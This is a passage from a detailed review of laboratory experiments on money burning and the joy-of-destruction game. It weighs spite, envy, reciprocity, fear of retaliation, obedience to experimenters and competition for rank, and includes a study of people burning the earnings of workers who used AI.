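A more awkward problem is that the experimenters raised negative balances to zero, because they could not ask players to pay them. A player who expected the others to wipe out her earnings could therefore burn their money without losing anything. More than a quarter of players went below zero. Zizzo and Oswald reply that this happened about as often to burners (26 percent) as to non-burners (28 percent), and that the burners who went bankrupt had not destroyed significantly more than other burners. But both comparisons use actual bankruptcies, and burning would have seemed free to anyone who expected to go bankrupt, whether or not they did.

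Expectations cause a similar difficulty for the whole experiment. Everyone decided at once, so a player might have burned others' money because she expected them to burn hers. Zizzo and Oswald concede that they could not measure these beliefs.

### Letting only one decision count

*Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory* (Zizzo 2000) dealt with expected retaliation and empty balances by changing one rule. All four players made their decisions as before, but the computer then picked one player at random and carried out only that player's decisions. Ann's choice mattered only if the computer picked her, and in that case nobody else could burn her money, so she had no reason to take the others' plans into account. Several burners also could not combine to bankrupt her, since only one player's decisions were carried out.

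Of the 72 participants, who played in Oxford in late 1999, 47.9 percent burned other players' money. On average, burners chose to destroy 1,099 doblons, or 6.59 pounds. Based on the allowances and gifts, the other three players together held about 4,200 doblons, so a typical burner chose to destroy roughly a quarter of their money.

The fall from 62.5 to 47.9 percent is a rough estimate of how much expected retaliation contributed to burning at Warwick. It may overstate the effect, because the two experiments also differed in place, instructions and mix of prices. When Zizzo compared only the sessions with a price of 0.25, he found no significant difference in the share of burners or in how much they destroyed. Nearly half of the players still burned when nobody could harm them in return. Some of them may have resented players they believed wanted to burn their money, even though the new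 rule removed that threat.

Disadvantaged and advantaged players burned at almost the same rate, 48.6 and 47.2 percent. These similar rates are weaker evidence against envy than they seem, because in most sessions one of the two advantaged players would have had less money than the other. Only the richest player in each group had nobody to envy, and Zizzo does not report that player's choices separately.

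A referee suggested that players paid for the fun of "playing god", or to avoid boredom. Zizzo answered that they could play with everyone's money on screen for free, and that many did so before choosing to burn nothing. He also argued that people would buy less entertainment at a higher price, but the decision to burn hardly responded to price. This second argument would also rule out envy, because envious people should burn less often when it costs more.

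Zizzo's most informative result about spite comes from another experiment in the same paper. Players paid a fixed fee of 10 percent of their own earnings and could then make as many changes as they liked. In half of the sessions they could destroy money or move it between other players, but could not take any for themselves. Because further destruction was free once the fee was paid, an unconditionally spiteful player would have destroyed everything the others had. Only two of the 32 active players whom Zizzo counts did so, which suggests that the rest wanted a particular distribution of money rather than the lowest possible payoffs for everyone else.

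In the remaining sessions, players could also steal. Stealing hurts the victim as much as burning does and enriches the thief, so neither a selfish nor a spiteful person has any reason to burn money she could steal. About a third of players still did both. Zizzo takes this as a sign that ideas of fairness influenced them.

### More burning by people who are ahead

If envy were the main motive, people should burn more when they are behind. Abbink, Masclet and van Veelen (2011) tested this in *Reference Point Effects in Antisocial Preferences*, with 318 participants at the University of Rennes. Half were deciders, and the other half were passive partners who could not retaliate. A decider could pay 10 points to destroy 50 of her partner's. By the two-player condition, she would do this only if her α is above 0.25 when she is behind, or her β is below −0.25 when she is ahead. In some tasks she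 had 50 points and her partner had 50 to 600, and in others her partner had 50 and she had up to 600.

Other deciders faced the same choices described as creating money. Suppose Ann has 100 points and Ben has 50. In the destruction version, she can pay 10 points to destroy Ben's 50, leaving them with 90 and 0. In the creation version, they start with 90 and 0, and she can accept or refuse an extra 10 points for herself and 50 for Ben. Both versions have the same two possible outcomes, and the harmful choice costs her 10 points in each. The appendix to *Experimental Insights on Anti-Social Behavior* gives the average rates of harmful choices.

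| How the choice was described | Decider ahead | Decider behind |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying money | 31% | 19% |
| Creating money | 17% | 30% |

People destroying money did so more often when they were ahead. In this group, 26 deciders burned more when ahead and 12 burned more when behind. They also burned more often when both players had 50 points than in any task where the partner had more. When the choice was about creating money, the pattern reversed and looked much more like envy.

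No formula based only on final payoffs can account for this reversal, since the payoffs are the same. Abbink and colleagues suggest that the option to destroy makes people think of the situation as a contest, while the option to create makes them think about cooperation and fairness. The passive partners did not anticipate the difference and expected the deciders to act out of envy under both descriptions.

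The 31 percent is harder to excuse than the burning at Warwick, because the partner was poorer, had done nothing and could do nothing. That rules out inequality aversion, negative reciprocity and pre-emptive retaliation, leaving spite, a wish for a bigger lead, or obedience to the cues of the experiment. Abbink and colleagues doubt that cues were responsible, because the overall rates of harm were almost the same in the version where harming meant acting and the version where it meant doing nothing (25 and 24 percent). But cues could still have affected the pattern within each version. Each harmful choice also cost less than 10 cents on average, because ten points were worth 1.25 euros and the experimenters paid out only one of 14 or more decisions.

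These results are compatible with the finding that Warwick players burned the richest most. A Warwick burner chose among three targets, so her choice shows whom she preferred to hurt once she had decided to hurt someone. A Rennes player had only one possible target and chose whether to burn at all. Being poor does not seem to make people burn, but those who do burn tend to pick the rich.

### Luck, effort and cheating

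In *Antisocial behavior in experiments*, Sanjaya (2023) reviews 46 studies of payoff destruction and identifies inequity reduction and pure spite as the main motives. Neither motive directly concerns how people got their money. Yet Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo found in their meta-analyses that players destroyed payoffs less often when the procedure for earning money treated them alike.

An unfair procedure can also make people harm someone who had no part in it. Grosch and Rau (2020), in *Procedural Unfair Wage Differentials and Their Effects on Unethical Behavior*, had participants work at a task, then randomly selected half of them to receive pay based on relative performance and gave the rest nothing. The unpaid workers destroyed significantly more of innocent co-workers' money than workers did under non-discriminatory rules. The strength of their dislike of inequality made no difference,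 and neither did their performance. Their behavior looks more like displaced anger than simple negative reciprocity or ordinary inequality aversion, since they were not punishing the person responsible.

Cheating has a similar effect. In 2018 Dietmar Fehr (not the Fehr of the Fehr–Schmidt formula) published an experiment in which people worked at a task, were paid for both their own and their relative performance, and could cheat to raise their scores. *Disadvantageous inequalities, effort and money burning* (Celse, 2021) reports that Fehr found more burning when inequality resulted from immoral behaviour, but that his design did not carefully separate reactions to effort from reactions to luck.

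Celse therefore compared the two directly. He analysed the choices of 184 people, each of whom had less money than a passive partner. For 109, a computer had assigned the money at random. For the other 75, it depended on how fast they and their partners had clicked a mouse for one minute. A participant could give up as much as a quarter of her own money, in ten steps, and giving up the full quarter made the two payoffs equal. If she had 4 euros and her partner 20, for example, giving up 1 euro would leave both with 3.

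In Celse's experiment, the burning rate was 32 percent when the partner's wealth came from luck and 39 percent when it came from effort, not a significant difference. Those who burned also burned more after effort, taking 6.4 of the ten steps on average, compared with 3.3 after luck. These results don't fit the explanation that people burn because they resent undeserved wealth, since they should then burn less when the partner has worked for it.

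Celse's explanation is that working hard and still falling behind intensifies envy and resentment. Burners in the effort condition had clicked too, so they may have been reacting more to their own wasted effort than to their partner's effort. The pay scales also make the comparison harder to interpret. Participants with the power to burn could earn only 4 or 16 euros, while their partners could earn 8, 20 or 32. Anyone who noticed that similar effort could bring such different rewards had reason to consider the procedure unfair. People may also feel that a minute of clicking does little to earn someone 32 euros. The experiment shows that paying people for performance does not automatically protect winners from having their money burned, but it is weak evidence that people don't care whether others deserve their earnings.

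### Money burning in Ethiopian villages

In *Social Preferences and Agricultural Innovation*, Kebede and Zizzo (2015) ran the game with 240 people in four farming villages in Ethiopia and 120 students in Addis Ababa. Players in groups of six received either 15 or 7 birr at random and could stake any part of it on a lottery that paid three times the stake half of the time. They could then burn the others' money by paying 0.1 birr for each birr burned. As in Zizzo's experiment, only one player's decisions in each group took effect. The game ran for three rounds, and participants took home about 80 birr, or four days' wages for an unskilled worker.

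They burned about 8 percent of the money available, far less than players in Britain. People burned nothing in more than half of the decisions, although only 72 of the 360 never burned any money. Burning declined with practice, from about 12 percent in the first round to 6 percent in the third. An experiment with a single decision, like the one at Warwick, may therefore overstate how much people would burn once they are used to the game.

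Players burned more from those who had received the larger sum, and more the further another player was ahead of them. Both findings fit the Fehr–Schmidt formula. But players who were rich relative to their group's average also burned more. Kebede and Zizzo think this is partly because they could afford to. Losing money to a burner in one round did not make people burn more in the next, even when they stayed with the same group, so revenge seems to have played little part.

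Kebede and Zizzo also found that in villages where people burned more money, households had adopted fewer farming innovations such as fertiliser, improved seed and new crops. One farmer told the project's researchers that better technology may raise yields but "increases the number of enemies one might have". People may hold back from getting ahead if they expect their neighbours to punish them for it. With only four villages, though, the correlation could easily reflect some other difference between them.

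### Burning the earnings of people who used AI

Niszczota and Grützner (January 2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, held the victims' earnings constant and varied only how hard they had worked. They asked online workers to count small pictures in five grids, for a bonus of 20 pence per correct answer. Some could press a button to see the answer from a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots. A second group of 491 people in the United Kingdom then received 40 pence each and could spend it to destroy the workers' bonuses, at a price of 0.2 pence per penny destroyed. Every worker they judged had answered all five questions correctly and earned the full 1 pound.

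The deciders destroyed about 10 percent of the bonus when the worker had no access to the AI or had access but did not use it. They destroyed more with each task she used it for, reaching 14 percent for one task, 25 percent for three and 36 percent for all five. Workers who only reported that they had not used the AI lost slightly more than those whose non-use was on record (11.5 percent against 9.7), presumably because some deciders did not believe them.

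Since the bonus was the same in every case, the Fehr–Schmidt formula and unconditional spite both predict the same amount of burning throughout. The additional 26 percentage points must come from how the deciders judged the worker, and those who burned more also tended to rate her as lazier and less competent. Workers had broken no rule by pressing the button, so the deciders were enforcing their own norm that people should earn money through effort. Celse's participants showed no such respect for effort, but they had lost out to the people they burned, whereas these deciders had not taken part in the task.

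Enforcing the norm cost very little, since destroying a whole bonus took 20 pence and at most one of each decider's 13 decisions counted. Seeing all the levels of AI use side by side may also have suggested to deciders that they should treat them differently, although the results were similar when Niszczota and Grützner looked only at the first set of choices each person saw. Disapproval of AI cannot explain the 10 percent that people destroyed when the worker had no access to AI. That could be spite, but deciders might also have felt behind when they compared their 40 pence with the worker's 1 pound bonus.

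## Destroying an equal partner's money in the joy-of-destruction game

In most money-burning games the players have unequal earnings, so someone who burns a richer player's money may be reacting to the gap. The joy-of-destruction game gives both players the same endowment, or endowments that are equal on average. Abbink and Sadrieh designed it to test whether people would still destroy money when their only apparent reason was the pleasure of doing it.

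### Forty students rating advertisements

Abbink and Sadrieh recruited 40 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands and paired them anonymously for the whole session. In each round the students earned money by filling in questionnaires about magazine advertisements. Each then chose, at no cost or gain to herself, how much of her partner's income to destroy, from nothing to 80 cents in steps of 10 cents.

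The experiment was designed to rule out other motives for destroying money. Each student received one, two or three questionnaires at random in every round, so both partners could expect to earn the same. Students worked for their money, which made them less likely to treat it as a windfall. The questionnaires also made the option to destroy less conspicuous and gave bored students something else to do. Because destruction was free, even a slight pleasure in it could be enough to make a student destroy a partner's money.

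In the open treatment, students saw exactly how much their partners had destroyed. In the hidden treatment, the experimenters also took away a random amount between 0 and 1.60 euros, and students saw only their total loss. To make up for this, the experimenters paid them 1.20 euros for a questionnaire instead of 80 cents. A total loss above 1.60 euros still revealed that the partner had destroyed some of the money. Of the 17 equally likely random losses, only one would expose a student who destroyed 10 cents, while eight would expose a student who destroyed 80 cents.

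Students destroyed money in 8.5 percent of decisions in the open treatment and 39.4 percent in the hidden one. Destruction soon faded in the open treatment but showed no downward trend in the hidden one. The difference was already significant in the first round, before anyone had a loss to avenge. Abbink and Sadrieh attribute the hidden destruction to "a visceral pleasure of being nasty" and conclude that students in the open treatment, where victims did retaliate immediately, held back out of fear rather than kindness. In both treatments, destruction rose sharply in the final round, when partners could no longer retaliate.

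The results are evidence against envy as the motive for destruction. A student with only one questionnaire had a two-in-three chance of being poorer than her partner, so an envious or inequality-averse student should have destroyed the most in those rounds. In the hidden treatment, students destroyed an average of 14.0 cents after one questionnaire, 22.1 after two and 12.6 after three, and none of these differences was significant.

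Students in the hidden treatment also did not destroy more after larger losses, but this is weaker evidence against revenge. The random loss averaged 80 cents and the partner's destruction only about 16 cents, so a student could infer little about what her partner had done from a large total loss.

Abbink and Sadrieh mention two other explanations. Students may have wanted to end up ahead of their partners, although research on fairness usually finds that people dislike being ahead as well as being behind. Or they may have destroyed money because they expected their partners to, which would mean that people suspect others of nastiness they may not feel themselves.

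Another problem is that destruction was free. A selfish student in the open treatment had a reason to leave her partner's money alone, because he might retaliate in the next round. In the hidden treatment she had much less to fear and lost nothing by picking an amount on a whim, so idle choices could produce a gap between the treatments even if nobody enjoyed the harm. The sample was also small. Forty students make only 20 pairs, and because partners could react to each other from round to round, their hundreds of decisions are not independent evidence.

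### A single round, at a price

Abbink and Herrmann removed the repetition and let each player destroy half of the other's money. Destroying 5 units cost the player 1, which gave selfish players a reason not to do it. In the hidden version, the other player might lose the money even if nobody chose to destroy it. According to Jeon and Mago, 10 percent of participants destroyed money in the open version and 25.8 percent in the hidden one.

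A wish for the other player to have less cannot by itself explain why players destroy more in the hidden version. In Levine's formula, Ann pays 1 dollar to destroy 5 of Ben's if a, the weight she gives his money, is below −0.2. If Ben has a one-in-three chance of losing the 5 dollars anyway, her dollar lowers his payoff by only 3.33 dollars on average, and she pays only if a is below −0.3. The formula therefore predicts less destruction in the hidden version.

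Abbink and Herrmann explain this by arguing that people find it morally easier to be nasty when they can hide it. Ben cannot tell whether to blame Ann, and she can tell herself that he might have lost the money anyway. If they are right, the extra destroyers in the hidden version already had some motive to destroy, though not necessarily spite, and shame or conscience would have restrained them in the open version.

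### Expecting the other player to do it

Both experiments let the two players destroy each other's money at the same time, so the main alternative explanation to spite is pre-emptive retaliation. Jeon and Mago report that, among Abbink and Herrmann's players who destroyed money, 85.7 percent in the open version and 56.3 percent in the hidden version expected their partners to do the same.

Combined with the rates of destruction, these figures imply that about 1 percent of all participants in the open version and 11 percent in the hidden one destroyed money without expecting their partners to do so. The estimates are rough because the percentages could be based on as few as 7 destroyers in the open version and 16 in the hidden one.

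Players' expectations are also hard to interpret. A spiteful player may assume that others are like her, or she may excuse what she has just done by saying she expected her partner to do the same. Either way, she would appear to be retaliating.

Ibanez and Saadaoui (2022), in *An experimental investigation on the dark side of emotions and its aftereffects*, give a formula in which spite and expected harm work together. In simplified notation, a player destroys money if

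S + R·p ≥ c

Suppose a player destroys her partner's money when S + pR is at least c, where S is her pleasure in destroying, p is the chance that her partner will destroy her money, R is the strength of her wish to retaliate, and c is the price of destroying. If c = 1, S = 0.6 and R = 2, she leaves her partner's money alone when she trusts him, but destroys it once she sees a 20 percent chance that he will destroy hers. At 20 percent, neither motive would be enough without the other, so calling her just spiteful or just retaliatory would be misleading.

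Ibanez and Saadaoui tested these ideas with 172 people in Montpellier. Each had 100 tokens, worth 15 euros, and could pay 10 tokens to destroy 50 of a partner's in an open, one-shot game. The experimenters first showed participants pictures meant to make them happy, sad or neither, but the pictures had no significant effect on destruction. Across all participants, 10.5 percent destroyed money, close to Abbink and Herrmann's figure for the open version.

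On average, participants expected 22.9 percent of the others to destroy money, more than twice the share who did. A participant's own probability of destroying money rose by about 5 percentage points for each additional person in ten she expected to do so. It rose by about 9 percentage points for each one-point increase on a five-point scale of Machiavellianism, a personality trait marked by manipulation and a readiness to use any means to an end.

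The Machiavellianism score, which Ibanez and Saadaoui use to measure spite, is a poor measure of it. One of its items, "Make sure your plans benefit yourself, not others", describes selfishness, and a selfish person would not pay 10 tokens for nothing. The evidence about expectations is more direct but has the same problem as Abbink and Herrmann's.

Staněk and colleagues describe an experiment in which Johanna Jauernig and Matthias Uhl changed participants' expectations, instead of only measuring them, by letting participants make a binding promise not to burn their partners' money. Participants then harmed partners who had not made this promise more often than those who had. An unconditionally spiteful person would have treated both alike. Fear of having their own money burned explains the difference, but resentment might too, since refusing to make a harmless promise looks unfriendly.

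### Games in which only one player can destroy

A simpler way to remove pre-emptive retaliation is to give only one player the power to destroy. Experimenters have done this in several games, with mixed results.

In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) had pairs accumulate earnings over many rounds. In any round, a player could pay to "deactivate" the other. A deactivated player lost all accumulated earnings, earned much less afterwards and could not retaliate. When both players had this power, destruction reached 77.8 percent, as Jeon and Mago report, mostly in the first round. Pairs that got through it peacefully came to trust each other and seldom attacked later. When only one player could deactivate the other, nobody did. Abbink and de Haan concluded that players did not attack out of pure nastiness, but strongly feared that their partners would.

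Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi used a faster game, which *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) describes in detail. Two players with 1,500 yen each could press a button within 60 seconds. The first to press it paid 100 yen, and the other lost 1,000 yen and could no longer strike. Almost half of the players attacked when both could, but only one of 26 did when the other player had no button. With so few people, the true rate in that second case could be as high as about 20 percent.

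An attack here protects the attacker's own money, unlike destruction in Ann and Ben's game. A purely selfish player who is sure of being faster gains by attacking if she thinks the chance of being attacked is above 10 percent, because she pays 100 yen to avoid losing 1,000. The high attack rates in the two-sided versions are therefore evidence of fear and need not involve any wish to retaliate.

Simunovic and colleagues also gave players a way to defend themselves without hurting the other player. According to Jeon and Mago, most of those who had previously attacked then chose this defence, which a spiteful player would have had no reason to do.

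*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* also reports a new two-sided experiment with 176 students in Japan. Each student started with 1,000 yen and could lose only 500 if attacked. In this version, 19.3 percent attacked. The lower rate fits the fear explanation, since a selfish player should now strike only if she thinks the chance of being attacked is above 20 percent. But spite could also explain the lower rate, because the 100 yen spent on an attack now destroys less of the other player's money.

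Two other experiments let only one player in each pair destroy the other's money. In *Destructor Game* (Kessler, Ruiz-Martos and Skuse, 2012), destroying part of the partner's earnings was free, and random losses disguised it. About 15 percent destroyed money, fewer than in comparable two-sided games, and Kessler and colleagues concluded that at least some people find destruction intrinsically pleasurable. Destruction was also free in an online experiment that Jeon, Mago and S. M. Chowdhury ran in 2026 with more than 400 Americans. Before they added information about partners' incomes or politics, 11.5 percent destroyed money.

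| Experiment | Price of destroying | Destroyed when only one player could | Destroyed when both could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbink and de Haan | Costly | 0% | 77.8% |
| Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi | 100 yen to destroy 1,000 | 4% | Almost half |
| Kessler and colleagues | Free | 15.5% | Not tested |
| Chowdhury, Jeon and Mago | Free | 11.5% | Not tested |

In these four experiments, people destroyed a passive partner's money when doing so was free and almost never when they had to pay. But the two costly games also differed in letting a player destroy most or all of the partner's earnings, which may trouble people more than destroying a smaller share.

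In Abbink, Masclet and van Veelen's experiment in Rennes, some deciders did pay to burn a passive partner's money, even when both players had the same amount. This complicates the pattern, but each burning cost them less than 10 cents on average. People seem willing to harm a passive equal when it costs them little or nothing, but there is much less evidence that they will do so at a substantial cost.

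A destroyer may not see a passive partner as an equal. In the American experiment, the 11.5 percent who destroyed money knew nothing about their partners' incomes, and some may have imagined that their partners were better off.

### Sorting 300 students by motive

Staněk and colleagues tried to measure how common each motive is. They had 300 Czech and Slovak students make three sets of choices without knowing what would come next. Burning was free in all three sets.

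In the simultaneous game, each player had 60 Czech crowns, about 2.30 euros, and both decided at the same time whether to destroy 30 of the other's crowns. Each player then estimated the probability that her partner had destroyed her money, and was rewarded for accuracy.

The experimenters then rematched the players. Using the strategy method, they asked each player whether she would burn 30 crowns of her new partner's money if he had burned in the simultaneous game, and whether she would if he had not. His earlier choice now applied to her money, so if he had burned, she had 30 crowns and he had 60 before she chose.

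In the remaining task, the player had 30 crowns and could destroy 30 of the 60 that belonged to an inactive partner in another session. Some students did this task before the other tasks, and the order did not affect their choices.

The pattern of answers determined each student's type:

| Type | Burns if the partner burned | Burns if the partner did not burn | Burns a richer, inactive partner's money | Share of students |
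|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | No | No | No | 45.3% |
| Reciprocal | Yes | No | No | 45% |
| Inequality-averse | Yes | No | Yes | 6% |
| Spiteful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.7% |
| Inconsistent | Other patterns | | | 2% |

Staněk and colleagues use the Fehr–Schmidt formula for the inequality-averse type. For the reciprocal type, they use

U = x + θ·k·m

Here x is the player's money, k is her kindness to her partner, m is his kindness to her, and θ is positive and measures how much she cares about reciprocity. A player's kindness is the amount he leaves the other player minus the average of the amounts he could have left. Someone who could leave 60 or 30 crowns has a kindness of +15 if he leaves 60 and −15 if he leaves 30.

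If her partner burned her money, m is −15. Then k·m is +225 if she burns his money in return and −225 if she spares it, so she burns it. If he spared her money, the signs reverse and she spares his too. An inactive partner had no choice, so m is zero, the last term disappears, and she has no reason to burn.

These formulas also show how pessimistic a player must be to burn in the simultaneous game. If she thinks her partner will burn with probability p, his expected kindness is 15 − 30p. A reciprocal player burns only if this is negative, which requires p to be above one half. An inequality-averse player burns if p is above β/(α + β), which is 41 percent with Nunnari and Pozzi's averages.

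Only 8.6 percent of students burned in the simultaneous game, so either few were that pessimistic or few acted on it. The published percentages imply that 26 students burned. Of these, 15 were reciprocal, five spiteful, two inequality-averse and four inconsistent. All five spiteful students burned, as the definition requires, but only 15 of the 135 reciprocal students did.

The claim in the paper's title, *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, is therefore based on a comparison of 15 burners with five. The 45 percent figure is the share of students who would retaliate against a partner who had already burned their money, which is negative reciprocity. In the simultaneous game, most of the same students left their partners' money alone.

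The students' own estimates of how likely they were to be burned support the link between expectations and burning. Among the 153 who followed their partners' choices, each extra percentage point in that estimate raised the chance of burning by half a percentage point. For a given expectation, less empathetic students were more likely to burn. The spiteful students also scored significantly lower than the rest on an empathy questionnaire, but this result is fragile because there were only five of them.

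### The missing difference between open and hidden burning

Staněk and colleagues ran the simultaneous game in both an open and a hidden version. In the hidden version, each player had a one-in-three chance of earning only 30 crowns whatever the partner did. The rates of burning did not differ significantly between the two versions. The experiment would have had a 93 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Abbink and Herrmann found.

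Staněk and colleagues treat this as a first sign that people had motives other than spite. The failed replication bears most directly on the idea of moral costs. If being able to hide eases people's consciences about being nasty, it should have increased burning here too, especially since burning was free. A smaller effect could still exist. Experiments with few participants tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, and a study looking for an effect of the original size could miss a smaller one.

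The result is less damaging to Abbink and Sadrieh's experiment, because their pairs stayed together for several rounds and hiding protected a destroyer from retaliation by the same partner. A one-shot game carries no such danger in either version, so hiding offers less protection.

### How well the classification isolates spite

The low figure for spite is more convincing because students could burn their partner's money for free, and only five of 300 did so throughout. Even if all six inconsistent students were also spiteful, the share would be below 4 percent.

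But when burning is free, weak reciprocity also counts as much as strong. Someone who would never pay for revenge may take it when it costs nothing, and she is then classified as reciprocal along with someone who would give up half her earnings for it. The classification counts people with each motive without measuring how strong it is, so the proportions could change if burning cost money. The "nice" group may also include many selfish people who left things as they were.

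The definition of spite is also demanding. To count as spiteful, a student had to burn the money of a partner who had deliberately spared her. Some people might enjoy hurting a stranger but feel unable to harm someone who has just treated them well. Others might wait for an excuse and burn only when the partner has burned first. Staněk and colleagues would classify neither group as spiteful, and would count the second as reciprocal.

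Malicious envy could also explain the behavior of their "inequality-averse" group. These students burned the money of a person who had twice as much as they did and had done nothing to them. To tell envy from inequality aversion, the experimenters would need to see what the same students do when they are ahead. Adding this whole group to the spiteful students gives 7.7 percent who would harm an innocent person under at least some conditions.

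Even that figure is surprisingly low. With 30 crowns against 60, the Fehr–Schmidt formula gives a student a utility of 30 − 30α if she does nothing and 30 if she burns, so she should burn if her α is above zero. Nunnari and Pozzi's average α is 0.467, yet more than nine in ten students left the richer partner's money alone. Many people who dislike being behind apparently also dislike destroying money, or harming someone who has done them no harm, and the formula has no term for either.

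### What remains after retaliation is removed

Jeon and Mago read the literature differently from Staněk and colleagues. They accept that fear and expected retaliation cause much of the destruction, but note that 11 to 15 percent of participants destroyed a passive partner's money in one-sided games run by Kessler and colleagues and by their own team. Because these participants had nothing to fear or avenge, Jeon and Mago conclude that some of them enjoy doing harm.

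The gap between 1.7 percent and 11 to 15 percent is partly due to what the partner had done. To count as spiteful in Staněk and colleagues' study, students had to burn the money of someone who had chosen not to burn theirs. A passive partner has been neither kind nor unkind, so someone who is mildly spiteful but also returns kindness could destroy a passive partner's money and spare a kind one's. Staněk and colleagues never offered their students a passive partner with the same earnings, although they recommend one-sided games for studying antisocial motives.

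The difference may also come from people who destroy for reasons unrelated to the victim, such as boredom. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment in which Müller, Schwieren and Spitzer gave participants another activity alongside the game, and destruction fell significantly. Having something else to do should not weaken a person's wish for others to have less, although it may distract her from acting on it. When the same experimenters described the money as the group's common property, destruction fell almost to zero. Boredom is a less likely explanation for that drop, which suggests that many destroyers had not been thinking about the loss to everyone.

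Boredom does not explain Abbink and Sadrieh's results very well. Both treatments involved the same tedious questionnaires, but the destruction rate was 8.5 percent in the open treatment and 39.4 percent in the hidden one. At most, boredom could have created an urge to destroy that fear of retaliation suppressed in the open treatment.

### Destroying because the experimenter asks

Participants may also destroy money because they think the experimenter wants them to. Karakostas tested this in his doctoral thesis, *Experimental Essays on Incentive Contracts and Obedience* (2012). He used Abbink and Herrmann's game, in which a player could give up 1 unit to destroy 5 of her partner's, and varied how strongly the experimenter encouraged destruction.

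Without encouragement, fewer than 20 percent of participants destroyed money, and asking them ten times whether they wanted to made no significant difference. When the instructions asked them to reduce their partners' income, without giving a reason, the figure rose above 40 percent. It reached about 60 percent when the experimenter repeated the request at intervals, and stayed near that level when the experimenter gave a reason or when the partner could not destroy anything in return. *Compliance and the power of authority* (Karakostas and Zizzo, 2016), the published version of this research, reports compliance of up to 60 to 70 percent.

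Karakostas's formula for the one-sided game shows what obedience has to overcome. A player destroys if

D − N > 1 + 4β

D is her satisfaction from looking good to the experimenter, and N is her satisfaction from looking good to her partner. The 1 is the price, and 4β is her discomfort at ending up 4 units ahead. With Nunnari and Pozzi's average β of 0.331, pleasing the experimenter has to be worth about 2.3 units more to her than pleasing her partner. A spiteful player has a negative β and needs less encouragement. Karakostas notes that D could also stand for pure joy in destruction, so the formula alone cannot separate a cruel player from an obedient one. The experiment can separate them because a request from the experimenter gives people no new reason to enjoy the harm.

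According to Pacific Standard's *The Complex Reasons We Comply With Authority*, the participants complied less from blind obedience than from a belief that they were contributing to important scientific work. Either motive could explain why they paid to hurt a stranger, even if they bore him no ill will.

These results do not show that obedience explains destruction in ordinary joy-of-destruction experiments, where nobody asks participants to destroy anything. The cue in those experiments is much weaker and consists mainly of being given the option to destroy. But weak cues can matter. About a third of Fleming and Zizzo's participants shredded their own vouchers in response to one, more than twice the share who destroyed a passive partner's money in either of the one-sided games where destruction was free.

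Abbink and de Haan's participants could destroy in every round, but none did so against a partner who could not do the same. Offering the option is evidently not enough to make people use it when destruction is costly and ruins the other player. Such a faint cue should have the most influence when destroying is free and the damage is modest, which are the conditions in which Jeon and Mago find their evidence of intrinsic pleasure.

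## Paying for rank among adults, young children and chimpanzees

Someone who destroys the money of a partner who has the same amount may only want to be ahead. Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014), in *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, separated rank from money by letting people pay to change scores that had no effect on anyone's wage.

The 585 participants were undergraduates in Rennes and Lyon. Each earned 1 euro a round for ten rounds, regardless of how much work they did. The work was decoding numbers into letters for two minutes. The experimenters chose this task because it was boring, and they left magazines in every cubicle for anyone who preferred to read. Participants worked in groups of three, and the computer formed new groups each round.

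In the simplest version of the experiment by Charness and colleagues, participants learned nothing about the others' scores and decoded an average of 23.2 items a round. In another version, they saw all three scores after each round and averaged 28.8. The share of decisions to do no work fell from 7.8 to 0.6 percent. People who finished low in one round also worked harder in the next, although winning earned them no extra money. Charness and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have learned from the scores how much work was normal, which could raise effort even if nobody wanted to win.

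### Raising one's own score or lowering someone else's

In two other versions, participants could pay to change the scores after the two minutes ended. In one, they could add up to 20 points to their own score, and in the other, they could anonymously take up to 20 points from each of the other two participants. Each point cost 5 cents, and participants who were sabotaged still received their full wage. Some sessions also gave the top scorer a gold medal on screen and the bottom scorer a donkey hat.

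| Share of participants who paid | To lower others' scores | To raise their own score |
|---|---|---|
| In an average round, without medals and hats | 7% | 15% |
| In an average round, with medals and hats | 14% | 15% |
| At least once in ten rounds, without medals and hats | 35% | 35% |
| At least once in ten rounds, with medals and hats | 51% | 41% |

Without the medals and hats, participants bought about twice as many points for themselves as they took from others (0.85 a round against 0.41), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. With the medals and hats, participants took more from others, 1.07 points a round, while the number they bought for themselves hardly changed.

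The preference for raising one's own score may be partly due to price. Suppose the scores are 30, 27 and 20. The player in last place can come first by adding 11 points to her own score, which costs 55 cents. To come first by sabotage, she has to lower both of the other scores to 19, which takes a total of 19 points and costs 95 cents. A player who cared only about rank, and had no scruples about sabotage, would still prefer to raise her own score. No participant had both options, so the experiment cannot show which one people would choose.

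Most of this sabotage looks like an attempt to climb in rank. Participants sabotaged the person directly above them or someone tied with them, so the player in last place tended to attack the one in the middle rather than the winner. People who simply enjoy doing harm have no reason to be so selective, and neither do people who pay only because the option is there, as the participants who shredded vouchers in Fleming and Zizzo's experiment may have done. Some of the sabotage was misdirected revenge, because people who had lost points in one round sabotaged more in the next, when they faced a different group.

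Since the victims lost no money, the sabotage counts as spite only if a person's rank is part of her payoff. Participants could also see at the start of each round how often their new partners had finished first and last, so they may have paid for rank to impress strangers or to avoid looking foolish. Those who paid in a given round typically spent only 20 to 28 cents.

Groups from the same school sabotaged one another less but bought more points for themselves. Rivalry among peers apparently made people want a higher rank without making them more willing to harm others.

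The possibility of sabotage lowered scores more than the sabotage itself did. Without medals and hats, final scores averaged 25.1 when participants could sabotage one another, 3.7 points lower than when they could only see the ranking. Sabotage accounted for only about 0.4 points of this difference, and the rest came from participants doing less work.

### Avoiding last place

People may care more about some ranks than others. In *Last-Place Aversion*, Kuziemko, Buell and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned participants to ranks in a distribution of money. People in last place accepted gambles that might lift them out of it, but people in other places rejected the same gambles. In a modified dictator game, participants chose whether to give money to the person one rank above or one rank below them. Those in second-to-last place were the most likely to choose the person above. According to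 the 2011 version of the paper, giving cost them nothing.

Suppose three players have 1, 2 and 3 dollars, and the middle player must give an extra 2 dollars to one of the others. If she gives it to the poorest, the other two both have 3 dollars and she drops to last. If she gives it to the richest, the others have 1 and 5 dollars and she stays in the middle. Her choice is therefore evidence of whether she cares about rank.

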